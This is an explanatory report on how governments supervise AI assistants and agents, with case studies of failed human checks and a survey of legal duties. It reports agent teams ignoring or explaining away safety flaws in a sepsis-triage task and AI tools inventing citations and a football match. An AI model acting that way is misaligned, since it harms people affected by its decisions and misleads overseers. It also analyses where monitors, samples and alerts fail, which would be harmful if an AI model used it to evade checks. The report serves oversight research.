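Some politicians and managers already treat AI as a reason to employ fewer people. Shorey reports that Rich McCormick, a Republican congressman from Georgia, defended the firing of 1,200 workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention by saying their jobs duplicated what AI could do. In Idaho, which was struggling to fill state posts, the state's head of human resources said technology would have to do many of the jobs. Even a mediocre tool may help when a post would otherwise stay empty, but a tool that replaces fired workers has to do their work about as well as they did.

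Shorey argued in July 2025 that governments were cutting staff before the technology could replace them. AI agents have since become much more capable, so some of the jobs she had in mind may now be easier to automate. But that doesn't justify a cut that an agency made without measuring what its staff did. The British trials don't justify one either. If 20,000 people each save 26 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, the total is equivalent to about 1,150 full-time staff. No department could cut 1,150 people on that basis, however, because the time saved is spread across thousands of people and, according to staff at the Department for Work and Pensions, most of it has already gone into other work.

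Unions have tried to give staff a say before such decisions. In 2025 Pennsylvania's governor, in partnership with the union that represents the state's benefits and social services workers, ordered the creation of a group to assess AI from the workers' point of view. Such a group could tell an agency which tasks the tool removes and which it only moves to someone else. But its members would have an interest in finding that their jobs are still necessary, so the agency would want case records as well as their testimony.

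In the trials and records so far, many officials still do their own work, using AI for help and checking its output as they go. There is much less evidence of the predicted move to directing AI agents or verifying their decisions. Microsoft added agents to Copilot partway through the cross-government trial, but the Government Digital Service left them out of its analysis. Staff who tried the agents found that they struggled to identify which documents their answers came from, which would make verification harder. Staff may also be using AI informally more than the records show. Shorey cites a 2023 survey in which mayors said that only 2% of cities were using AI, and a 2024 survey in which more than half of senior government workers said they used it regularly. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, but staff may well have changed how they work before their employers changed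 any job descriptions.

Better evidence need not be expensive. The Department for Business and Trade gave about 300 of its 1,000 licences to staff picked at random. It could have compared their work with that of similar staff it hadn't picked, which would have avoided the bias from studying keen volunteers. Instead it relied on diaries, which were returned by about a third of the volunteers and fewer than a fifth of the staff picked at random. A benefits agency that repeated the exercise could measure how many claims each group decided, how long claimants waited and how many decisions tribunals overturned. It could also ask both groups to record, for one week a year, the hours they spent on their own cases and on checking a machine's work.

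## AI agents in operation: what their supervisors do

Copilot leaves the next step to the official, so the British trials couldn't show how people supervise software that takes the next step itself. Some agencies now run such software. The chief information officer of the US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, said nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were already running autonomously (Konkel, 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*).

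### Nearly 200 bots at a supply agency

The number doesn't show how much each bot decides, and the agency also calls quite simple software a "bot". *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) describes scripted bots at the agency's weapons-support branch that notify suppliers, route referrals, retrieve proof of delivery and tidy up after the agency awards a contract. Staff who know the work learn to program, interview colleagues about how a process runs, then write the bot's steps. Before release, they test each bot under conditions where it should work and conditions where it should fail, and they keep the test plans for auditors. Across 20 uses, the bots completed more than 75,000 records and saved about 18,000 hours, which is roughly 14 minutes a record, or a year's work for ten people.

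These scripted bots are not AI agents, because people set every step in advance. They resemble the Dutch student-grant software, except that some of the people who understood the casework became the bots' designers. If many of the agency's nearly 200 bots are closer to these scripts than to agents that choose their own steps, the agency has handed over much less discretion than one might infer from their number.

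*DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Adarryl Roberts, chief information officer of the Defense Logistics Agency, said that AI should help people make decisions, not make them. He added that it was not yet completely trustworthy and that staff needed training in how far to trust it. A month later, in the agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026), he predicted a "digital employee" but described it as an assistant to existing staff. Autonomous bots fit this view if they act alone only on steps that need little judgement, such as chasing a delivery note. Neither Skelton nor Mahoney says how often anyone reviews a bot's finished work.

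Other American security bodies describe having a person involved when decisions are made. AI agents inform purchasing plans at Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation, as Vincent (2026) reports in *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak*. This gives the agents less power than if they made the purchases themselves, and it lets an official stop a bad idea. A CIA official named Raman wants human oversight at critical decision points and human review of all data analysis, according to GovCIO Media's *Beyond Automation*.

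Two European systems have narrower powers. Estonia's rebuilt Bürokratt is meant to look up government data, and Valencia's SALER can only raise alerts. A system that only looks up data can still give a citizen a wrong answer, but it doesn't change her record.

### What changes when software acts

*Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes the human role as setting the goal and the boundaries rather than directing each step. Supervising an agent therefore differs from approving a letter or a label, even when the official takes equal care in both.

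Suppose an agent handles Anna's claim in ten steps, from opening her file to sending the decision, and gets each step right 99% of the time. If no step corrects an earlier mistake, it gets all ten right only about 90% of the time. Peter, who approves the result, sees a refusal at £360 but not the third step, where the agent had to decide what to do about overtime.

Some steps also take effect immediately. If the agent emails Anna's employer to ask about the £540 week, the employer learns that she has claimed a benefit. Peter can reject the agent's decision the next morning, but the employer will still know about the claim.

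An agent's steps may cross several departments. It might take Anna's earnings from the tax authority and her rent from the council, then write its decision into the benefits system. If it refuses her claim based on a tax record that is two months old, the tax authority sees an ordinary query and the benefits office sees an ordinary refusal, so neither has a reason to investigate.

Finally, agents may produce more than their supervisors can read. The Defense Logistics Agency was processing about 10,000 automated contract orders a day by late 2025, according to *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency's end-to-end operations, CIO says*. At 20 seconds each, about the time reviewers spent on Consult's labels, checking every order would take 56 hours a day, which is full-time work for seven or eight people. At five minutes each, it would take more than 100 people.

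Claimants also use AI, which may further increase the volume of claims. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 potential cases of surges in submissions to government from 11 jurisdictions. Some German social courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. The evidence that AI caused these surges is uneven, and only some of them began around the release of ChatGPT. Whatever the cause, an office whose claims rose by 55% while its staff stayed the same could read only about 65% of them as carefully as before. Fees would quickly reduce the number of claims but would also deter people who need the service.

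### Approval by separate offices

Agencies already have staff who supervise new technology, but they mostly do so before it is in use. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) examines whether this arrangement is adequate for AI agents. It identifies five areas that an agency has to govern, based on earlier research.

| Area | What the agency needs |
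|---|---|
| Distributed implementation | Clear responsibility for each part of the system, and good communication between units |
| Visibility | A register of its agents, and live monitoring of what they do |
| Evaluation | Tests of the whole system before release, designed with the staff who do the work |
| Security | Protection against people who trick the agent, steal data through it or overload it |
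| Auditing | Independent checks on the monitoring, testing and security |

In interviews for the study, six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, which often had the power to veto a project. Project teams went to these units when something changed, for instance when they started a project, used a new kind of data or moved from a trial to a prototype. A unit's involvement generally ended once it had approved the project. Relations could be adversarial, and some teams reduced a project's scope before showing it to a unit that might block it.

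Approving software before it is used works tolerably if the software doesn't change afterwards. But suppose a data-protection officer approves an agent that reads payslips. In April a payslip is missing, and the agent finds the same information in bank statements that the claimant uploaded for another purpose. Nobody has started a project or added a feature, so nobody calls the officer. If the agent had to ask her about every such choice, she would have no time for anything else. Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents make these choices too often for units that already find communication burdensome, so oversight must be continuous.

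At this scale, a delay in detecting a problem can let many errors through. If an agent handling 10,000 orders a day starts to get an extra 1% wrong just after a quarterly review, it makes about 6,000 additional errors in the 60 working days before the next review.

Schmitz and colleagues want to move much of the daily oversight to the departments that use the agents, with some central control. Peter's department can recognize a strange claim, whereas a cybersecurity unit may see only that the agent opened a permitted file. They also recommend separate tools for the two groups, since a caseworker can't do much with a technical log. However, their interviewees described operational staff as already overloaded and likely to see oversight of imperfect tools as another burden. If Peter were given this responsibility without a smaller queue, he would do very little additional supervision.

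Six interviews can't show how common these problems are, especially as the officials came from a course that the first author coordinated. The interviews concerned digital projects in general, so the conclusion about agents is an inference, though it seems sound for choices that agents make while working. One-off approval still suits firm prohibitions, such as a rule that no benefits agent may open medical records, as long as somebody checks that the software enforces them.

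### A human in the loop after staff cuts

At a Washington technology summit in October 2026, American officials disagreed publicly about keeping a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called it "untenable" because cuts had left the department without the staff or contractors to do it. He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back.

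Rojas proposed giving each agent "minimal privileges, minimal role", meaning access only to what its task requires. He would let an agent run without a person only where the agency had a good framework for managing risk, had analysed its networks and had a buffer between its internal systems and the outside world. The department would continuously monitor networks and tools under "zero trust", a security approach in which users and programs don't get access just because they are inside the network. He also wanted more regulation of AI.

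Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, defended keeping humans involved. He argued that AI had made the security threat real and that defences that agencies had thought extremely secure could become meaningless. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, because whoever hands it over remains responsible for what follows.

Rojas is right that a safeguard needs staff. A rule that somebody must approve every action does little good if that person has 2,000 actions to approve in a morning. But a shortage of reviewers is also a reason to give agents less to do, and it doesn't show that their work is safe to leave unread. His safeguards also come from network security, where the main danger is an agent reaching something it shouldn't, whereas the agent that refuses Anna uses only the files and powers it is supposed to have.

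Phogat's argument about responsibility is sound but limited, because an agency can be responsible for an error that none of its reviewers caught, and reviewers in the wildlife experiment missed many. His point about security is a stronger objection to Rojas. If attackers can get past the barriers, an agency that relies on barriers instead of people loses its main protection. A person approving routine outputs might also miss the attack, but could at least refuse a strange payment.

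The two officials were discussing IT and security, and neither presented data on errors. Which of them is right depends on what an agent can do before anyone intervenes. Minimal privileges and monitoring are a reasonable substitute for approval when an agent drafts reports or sorts files that staff can restore, but a poor one when it can stop the money someone needs for rent.

### What the published tests leave out

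A supervisor would like to know how often an agent goes wrong before deciding how closely to watch it. Researchers usually measure this with a benchmark, a standard set of scored tasks. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) examined more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks to see whether any of the benchmarks would suit a government agency.

One set of criteria for benchmarking AI agents draws on research on public administration. A benchmark should test a process in which later tasks depend on earlier ones, as a payment depends on an assessment. The tasks should be realistic and should come from the work of public agencies or from work under similar legal demands. The benchmark should also report what the agent costs to run and whether it treats different groups of people fairly.

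No benchmark met all of these criteria. Only 20.7% of the papers reported cost and 1.9% reported fairness. Just eight benchmarks tested a whole process specific to the public sector, in fields such as court administration, logistics and climate finance.

A language model did most of the classifying, so the figures depend on its accuracy. The researchers compared its labels with their own on a sample drawn from 54 papers. Agreement was weak on whether a benchmark tested a process, a label the model applied about three times as often as people did. The model was stricter than people about what counted as public-sector work, so there may be more than eight suitable benchmarks. The main result is more reliable than that count, because only one paper reported both cost and fairness, so only one could meet every criterion, and the model agreed well with people on both of those labels.

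A high score on a general benchmark is still useful evidence that an agent can follow instructions or use office software. But Peter's manager can't tell from the score how often the agent will misread irregular earnings, or whether its mistakes will hurt cleaners more than accountants. The agency could find out by running the agent on several hundred closed claims, including the letters and phone calls, and comparing the results by type of claimant. It would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

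### When every agent does its own part

Testing agents one at a time may not be enough either, because agencies will often use several together. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found across 12 tasks that teams of agents could do a job better than one agent but follow ethical standards less closely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

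In one experiment, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. These goals were incompatible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. To catch 95% of them, the software would have to treat at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445.

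One study compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software detected 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's, missing about 16 or 17 more of the 28 cases. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on this task but the smallest on another, so a supervisor can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team.

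Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the finished system was safe. When they did find a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. People normally want an agent to keep to its assigned task, but in a benefits office one agent might copy £540 correctly from the payslip, another might average the figures correctly and a third might write a clear refusal, with none of them responsible for asking whether the payslip covered a normal week.

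Reviews by other agents did not reliably fix this, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling agents to report concerns to the project manager did not reliably fix it either. The best remedy combined a document of safety requirements with a safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the work.

This remedy conflicts with Rojas's minimal privileges, because an agent with permission to correct anything can also damage anything. An agency could instead give the lead role to an official, or let the lead agent halt a case but not alter it. Srinivasan and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that passing concerns upwards is enough, though in their experiment the concerns went to another agent, not to a person with the power to stop the work. They tested only Anthropic's models, on tasks that forced a choice between safety and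 cost, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to ordinary casework. Diffusion of responsibility seems more likely to carry over, because agencies also divide cases into separate jobs.

### Supervising without reading everything

An agency that can't read every decision has several partial substitutes, and it matters that they fail on different cases.

| | Catches best | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples | Frequent errors, including kinds nobody expected | Rare errors, and harm that comes before the check |
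| Alerts | Warning signs that someone has defined | Errors that look routine |
| Limits on permissions | Actions the agent should never take | Wrong decisions within its powers |
| AI reviewers | Slips in volumes that people can't read | Errors that the reviewer shares with the agent |

If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% wrong, a daily random sample of 100 will contain about one error. Supervisors can use these samples to estimate the error rate within a few weeks, and to notice within days if it jumps to 6%. But about 99 of each day's 100 errors will take effect without being checked. A fault that affects one decision in 10,000, perhaps those for people with two employers and a hyphenated surname, would appear in the sample about once in 100 working days. The sampling rule for consultations doesn't help find such rare faults because it is meant to find common themes.

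Alerts direct attention better but produce a lot of work. Suppose an alert fires on 90 of the day's 100 errors and on 5% of the 9,900 correct decisions. Staff would receive 585 alerts, 90 of them real, and would need about 49 hours a day to deal with them at five minutes each. They would also learn that most alerts are false. Making the alert less sensitive would shorten the queue but let more errors through. Anna's claim would probably not trigger an alert at any setting.

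Of these methods, only limits on permissions prevent an action without anyone having to notice a problem. They can also reflect a judgement about which errors do most harm. For instance, an agency might let its agent award benefits up to a certain sum but require a person to make every refusal. Anna's claim would then reach Peter, who would still have to spot the overtime. But the agency would also pay some people who didn't qualify, and nobody would read their files. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. An agent that may read employers' addresses and send email can tell an employer about a claim, although neither permission explicitly covers this.

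AI reviewers can read all 10,000 decisions, and even a cheap one may catch missing documents, wrong dates and sums that don't add up. But a reviewer that uses the same model as the agent is likely to interpret "normal earnings" the same way, so it should have different information, such as recent tribunal rulings, just as a second human reviewer should. The agency should also decide what happens when the reviewer and the agent disagree, because the reviewer will have little effect if nobody has to answer its objections.

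These methods work better together, but only if the agency keeps some of them independent. If Peter audits only decisions that raised an alert or that the AI reviewer questioned, he will never see the errors that both missed, and his results will make the system look better than it is. Some of his sample has to come from decisions that neither flagged. He also needs the power to suspend the agent when he finds a pattern of errors, and a record of the agent's steps complete enough to show which other claimants the errors affected. Schmitz and colleagues warn that agencies with old systems and partly manual processes may not have such a record. In Peter's office, for example, it could be missing a phone call or a paper letter.

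## Case reports: how human checks have failed

An inquiry or a court may work out who should have noticed a long-running system failure. Five such cases have left good records of what the machine did, what a person should have checked, why the check failed and who found the error. None involved an AI agent. Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt mainly applied rules that people had written. The Dutch tax authority used a model that scored childcare benefit claims for risk of error. In the two most recent cases, both from 2025, people used AI assistants while preparing a document for a public body.

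### Averages that turned into debts

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. After the recession, the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). It also wanted the software to make as many of the decisions in the claims process as possible, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit noted in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

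MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the agency, and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two disagreed. According to the December 2020 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the system found that a claimant had committed fraud if she didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. It made the same finding if she ticked certain answers, even if she also said she hadn't meant to give false information. Fraud depends on intent, which the software had no way to assess. The system then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the sum, and could later intercept her tax refunds.

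Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped claiming benefits almost a year before the agency posted a questionnaire on her online account. She didn't answer it, and later admitted that she had been deleting the agency's emails. A year after that, the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

In most cases nobody had to check the finding. The agency's consultants had suggested that an examiner review each decision the software recommended, but an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. The consultants also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

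The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually reviewed all the fraud findings from this period that claimants hadn't appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

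An earlier and better-known figure of 93%, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), came from a review of only some of the cases. The agency said that most of the people it cleared had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud. MiDAS therefore often identified a real overpayment but wrongly labelled it as fraud, which carried the penalty.

The table suggests that involving a person helped, but not by how much, because the agency didn't refer cases to investigators at random and may have sent them the ones that looked most like fraud. Even so, the agency withdrew nearly 10,000 findings in which staff had taken part. The legal scholar Gilman writes that MiDAS accused over 40,000 people without any human involvement, which fits the first row. The second row is more informative about human checking.

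Staff could decide cases using the same "logic trees" as the software, so they were likely to repeat its mistakes, and they often lacked the facts they needed to notice them. Partway through the review of cases with staff involvement, the agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that 72% of reversals occurred because it had spread a claimant's wages evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who worked for the first six weeks and then lost her job would seem to have been working while she claimed. Anna's £540 payslip raises the same problem, except that Peter has five separate payslips to look at. An examiner with only a quarterly total could confirm the software's arithmetic but couldn't see which weeks the claimant had worked.

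The files also don't show clearly how much of the work staff did. An agency witness said an examiner had made the fraud decisions against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the log marked the decisive steps "batch", meaning automatic, and they took place within seconds of one another between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

Some people inside the agency saw the problem. In a later opinion in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan cites testimony from Stephen Geskey, an agency lawyer, that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The head of the unit that collected overpayments had no power to stop a collection. When claimants called her unit to question a decision, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service. The system had been running for nearly two years when the director turned off automatic fraud decisions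 in August 2015, after staff warned her that it was finding fraud too often. The fund that received the penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, which could have looked like success against fraud to people who didn't know the details.

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 its welfare agency ran a scheme, which became known as Robodebt, that compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If someone didn't explain a discrepancy, the system spread their annual income evenly over the year.

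Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the whole year. The system counts that A$500 as unreported income in every fortnight she claimed. If each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100 reduces her benefit by 50 cents, the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, even though she owes nothing.

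Before Robodebt, staff who found such a discrepancy normally investigated it, and they could require an employer to supply wage records. Under the new scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had left years earlier, even though they had the fewest means of checking it. A federal judge later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

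The royal commission that reported on Robodebt in 2023 found that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging of this kind did not fit the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. Carney could cancel only the debt he was reviewing, and the agency neither appealed his ruling nor changed the scheme. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato brought over her own debt.

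### A flag without a reason

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax officials manually reviewed the applications that a self-learning model, used from 2013, scored as most likely to be wrong. The officials saw the scores but not the reasons for them. The scores depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and in 2020 the country's data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

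An official who knows only that an application is "high risk" can't judge whether the suspicion is sound. He can look for faults, and a complicated application often contains one. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could then cost a family the whole year's benefit, because the tax authority read the law as requiring parents to repay all of it. The highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. Even an official who thought the fault trivial had little room to say so in his decision.

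The model caused only part of the harm. Many parents came under suspicion because investigators suspected their childminding agency of fraud, and human decisions about how harshly to treat mistakes caused much of the harm. Better explanations for the scores would have helped some families, but wouldn't have changed the rule on repayment.

A parents' lawyer, journalists and a few members of parliament uncovered the scandal over several years. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, had written that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors set the advice aside. A parliamentary committee published its findings in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month, shortly before Dutch civil servants took part in the school-board experiment.

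### Invented sources in a report on welfare penalties

Less than six years after Amato's case, a report for the Australian government quoted the judge on who must prove a debt, but she had written no such thing. A journalist pointed out that her orders didn't contain the numbered paragraphs the report cited, in a query released with the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *TCF Assurance Review* (2025) emails.

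The department had hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software through which Australia penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte (2025) later explained that its staff had used AI assistants to shorten an existing summary of Amato's case, and to complete and format draft citations from a list of sources. Both finishing tasks look clerical, so a reviewer might have expected small formatting errors rather than citations to books that did not exist.

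The staff who used the AI, Deloitte's reviewers and officials at the department all handled the text before publication. In September 2025 Deloitte wrote that its team had been trained to check AI output against the source material, and that the review had corrected some errors but not all. A month later, its chief executive wrote in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The first letter describes a check that missed errors, while the second suggests that staff did not do the check properly. The difference matters to an agency deciding whether to ask its contractors for better reviewers or for proof that the review was done.

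On 1 July, three days before delivery, a department official sent Deloitte a list of 12 problems with the footnotes. Nine were broken links, several caused by a stray space in the web address, and three concerned page numbers. Someone had evidently gone through the references carefully, but a check for broken links was unlikely to catch an invented book, which may have no web address to test.

A welfare academic, named by Fortune (2025) as Chris Rudge, found the errors because he knew the subject. That August, the Australian Financial Review was the first to report his concerns. The department learned of them from a journalist's query, which Rishniw (2025) reproduces in *Urgent response requested*, a collection of letters from a senior official there. The journalist wrote that Lisa Burton Crawford, a legal scholar, had confirmed that two books cited under her name did not exist. The report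 also gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney, who had ruled against Robodebt, and the welfare academic complained that it used the article to support a point about software design.

The department checked the report source by source only after this. Rishniw complained that Deloitte had never told her department that AI caused the errors. The department had approved AI for analysing computer code, not for preparing citations. She asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587.

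Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations. That may be true, since much of the review concerned computer code rather than legal scholarship. But readers of the original could not tell which claims had real sources. Correcting the report was also difficult. Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a full review before the firm supplied a new version in September, yet the department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists further corrections in February 2026. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that invented research had also appeared in a Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

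### A football match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety advisory group at Birmingham City Council decided that supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, could not attend a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban in a written report, which cited a match that never took place, against West Ham in November 2023, as the club's most recent in Britain. In a letter titled *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary traced the claim to a search using Microsoft Copilot (Cooke, 2026).

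Many people handled the claim. The police watchdog, the IOPC, says a member of staff allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. A senior officer compiled the report. Cooke found that officers at the most senior level of the force had approved it, but that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in preparing it. Cooke also found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit. The advisory group then received the report, and the chief constable defended it to a parliamentary committee. The IOPC is investigating five people, including the former chief constable, and has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

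After the advisory group's first meeting, its chair wrote to the police asking for a clearer rationale. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that the reply contained further inaccurate claims, some of which had also come from an AI search. Asking the police to justify their own account resembles Peter asking the agent whether its average is right. The committee recognised that the group would not have wanted to second-guess its partners, but pointed out that much of the evidence about the club's supporters was public.

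The chief constable also did not know what kind of error to look for. In December he told the committee that the West Ham claim came from "social media scraping", and in January he said that his force did not use AI. He corrected this six days later. The committee concluded that nobody had told him about Copilot, which staff had used without authorisation, but criticised him for not finding out after its first question. Similarly, Deloitte's client did not know that AI had prepared the citations it was checking.

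AI's role is easy to exaggerate. The invented match appeared in a report dated eight days after the group first decided on the ban, so it can't have caused that decision, although the group was meeting to reconsider the matter. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and attributes only the match to Copilot. But the Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam also came from Copilot, and the police had used some of those claims before the ban.

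But people misused the better information they had. The police report accused Maccabi supporters of throwing members of the public into a river. Dutch police told inspectors that the person who ended up in the water was a Maccabi supporter. Cooke and the committee both blamed confirmation bias, the officers' tendency to accept claims that fitted their existing view of the supporters. The same tendency appeared, more weakly, in the experiments on selective adherence.

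Outsiders again did much of the checking. The Sunday Times asked the Dutch police about the report's claims, and the police didn't recognise some of them. Inspectors later found out about the use of Copilot by interviewing the people involved.

### Five ways for a check to fail

These cases contain five kinds of failure, which call for different remedies.

| Failure | Clearest example | What might have helped |
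|---|---|---|
| No check | MiDAS findings made by computer alone | A person's decision before any demand for money |
| No time | The department's final look at Deloitte's draft | Tracing a sample of sources instead of testing every link |
| No information | Dutch officials with a score but no reasons | The grounds for the flag, and evidence from outside the system |
| No authority | The tribunal member who ruled against Robodebt | Power to suspend similar decisions |
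| Assuming someone else had checked | Birmingham's safety advisory group | One named person who must open each source |

Most of the cases belong in more than one row. In Michigan, for example, investigators lacked weekly wage data, and the agency's lawyer lacked the authority to change the rules. The evidence is weakest for lack of time. The department planned to send its last comments on Deloitte's 237-page report by the end of the next day, but officials may have read earlier drafts, and they had enough time to find stray spaces. The consultation trials and the complaints about staff cuts at the US Agriculture Department are better evidence that checkers can run out of time.

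The last row is the most troubling for anyone hoping to make AI safe by adding reviewers. If five people each have a 50% chance of spotting an invented match, and they check independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 3%. If the other four rely on the first person's check, the chance is still 50%. The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams behaved much like the second group. An office with five signatures on a document may therefore have had only one real check, or none. Counting signatures won't show which, but the office could ask each reviewer to record what they opened and compared.

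Adding authority is harder, because it means letting a junior person stop something that senior people want. Geskey, Carney and Palmen all recognised a problem years before their governments fixed it, so more training in spotting errors would not have helped them.

The people who found the errors mostly had their own source of facts. Crawford knew which books she had written, and the Dutch police knew who had gone into the water. Claimants in Michigan knew which weeks they had worked, but the agency treated silence as guilt and gave them little chance to use that knowledge. An agency could make much better use of what such people know by treating a complaint or successful appeal as a possible sign of a fault in the system and searching for other decisions with the same fault. If Anna wins her appeal over the overtime week, the agency should look for every other claimant with one unusual payslip.

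### What scandals leave out

Inquiries investigate failures, so these cases can't show how often human checks fail. When an official deletes a false citation, no inquiry follows and there is probably no record. If officials receive 100 documents with invented sources and catch 95, five reach the public. Five also reach the public if officials receive ten and catch five, but the failure rate is 50% instead of 5%.

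Individual documents also have weaknesses. The Michigan court was deciding only whether lawsuits could go ahead, so it did not make a final finding of blame. Deloitte had an interest in describing its mistakes as clerical. The AI assistant its staff used ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both now old, and newer models may invent fewer sources. These weaknesses cast little doubt on the five kinds of failure, which depend more on how an office organises its checks than on the software, but they are a reason not to use the cases to predict error rates.

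Officials also made mistakes before they had these systems. The Dutch grants officers who judged applicants by their sewing or their cars left no statistics, and a claimant they treated unfairly might never have found out. Mistakes in software are at least easier to trace. Michigan could identify every case that MiDAS had decided alone, but it would have struggled to identify the cases affected by a prejudice that some of its examiners shared.

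These cases don't show how much worse the machines were than people, because none includes a sound human error rate. The closest figure is again from Michigan, where judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions on appeal in the year to September 2016. By then trained staff were making all the fraud findings. But the 41% can't be compared with the 85% for MiDAS, because it covers decisions of every kind, people are more likely to appeal when they think the agency is wrong, and hearings often bring out facts that the agency never had. Michigan could have made a fair comparison by taking a random sample of the fraud findings that staff made after August 2015 and reviewing them by the same standard.

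## Legal duties to keep a human in the decision

In 2015, the director of Michigan's agency decided that staff should take over the fraud findings. A law can take that choice away from an agency by requiring a person's involvement. Without such a law, an agency may drop Peter's check because it costs £2 and saves £1.08. But the requirement protects Anna only if the person has to do something that could change the result.

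Five sets of rules ask for quite different things.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Decisions made solely by automated means, with legal or similarly serious effects | A legal ground for leaving the decision to software, plus safeguards | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems, including those that assess benefit claims | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
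| Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision | In force since February 2026 |
| US budget office memorandum M-25-21 | AI output that is a principal basis for a decision affecting rights or safety | Trained overseers, a way to intervene and a way to appeal | Issued April 2025 |
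| Canada's directive on automated decisions | The two highest of four levels of impact | A final decision by a person | Wording of 2021 |

### What "solely" means

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with proper safeguards. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, gives the allocation of welfare benefits as an example of a decision with legal effect. If no exception covers Anna's refusal, its lawfulness depends on whether Peter was involved enough that the decision was not solely automated.

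European regulators look for human involvement that is more than "a token gesture" and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Agencies could easily avoid the rule if clicking to approve a decision were enough.

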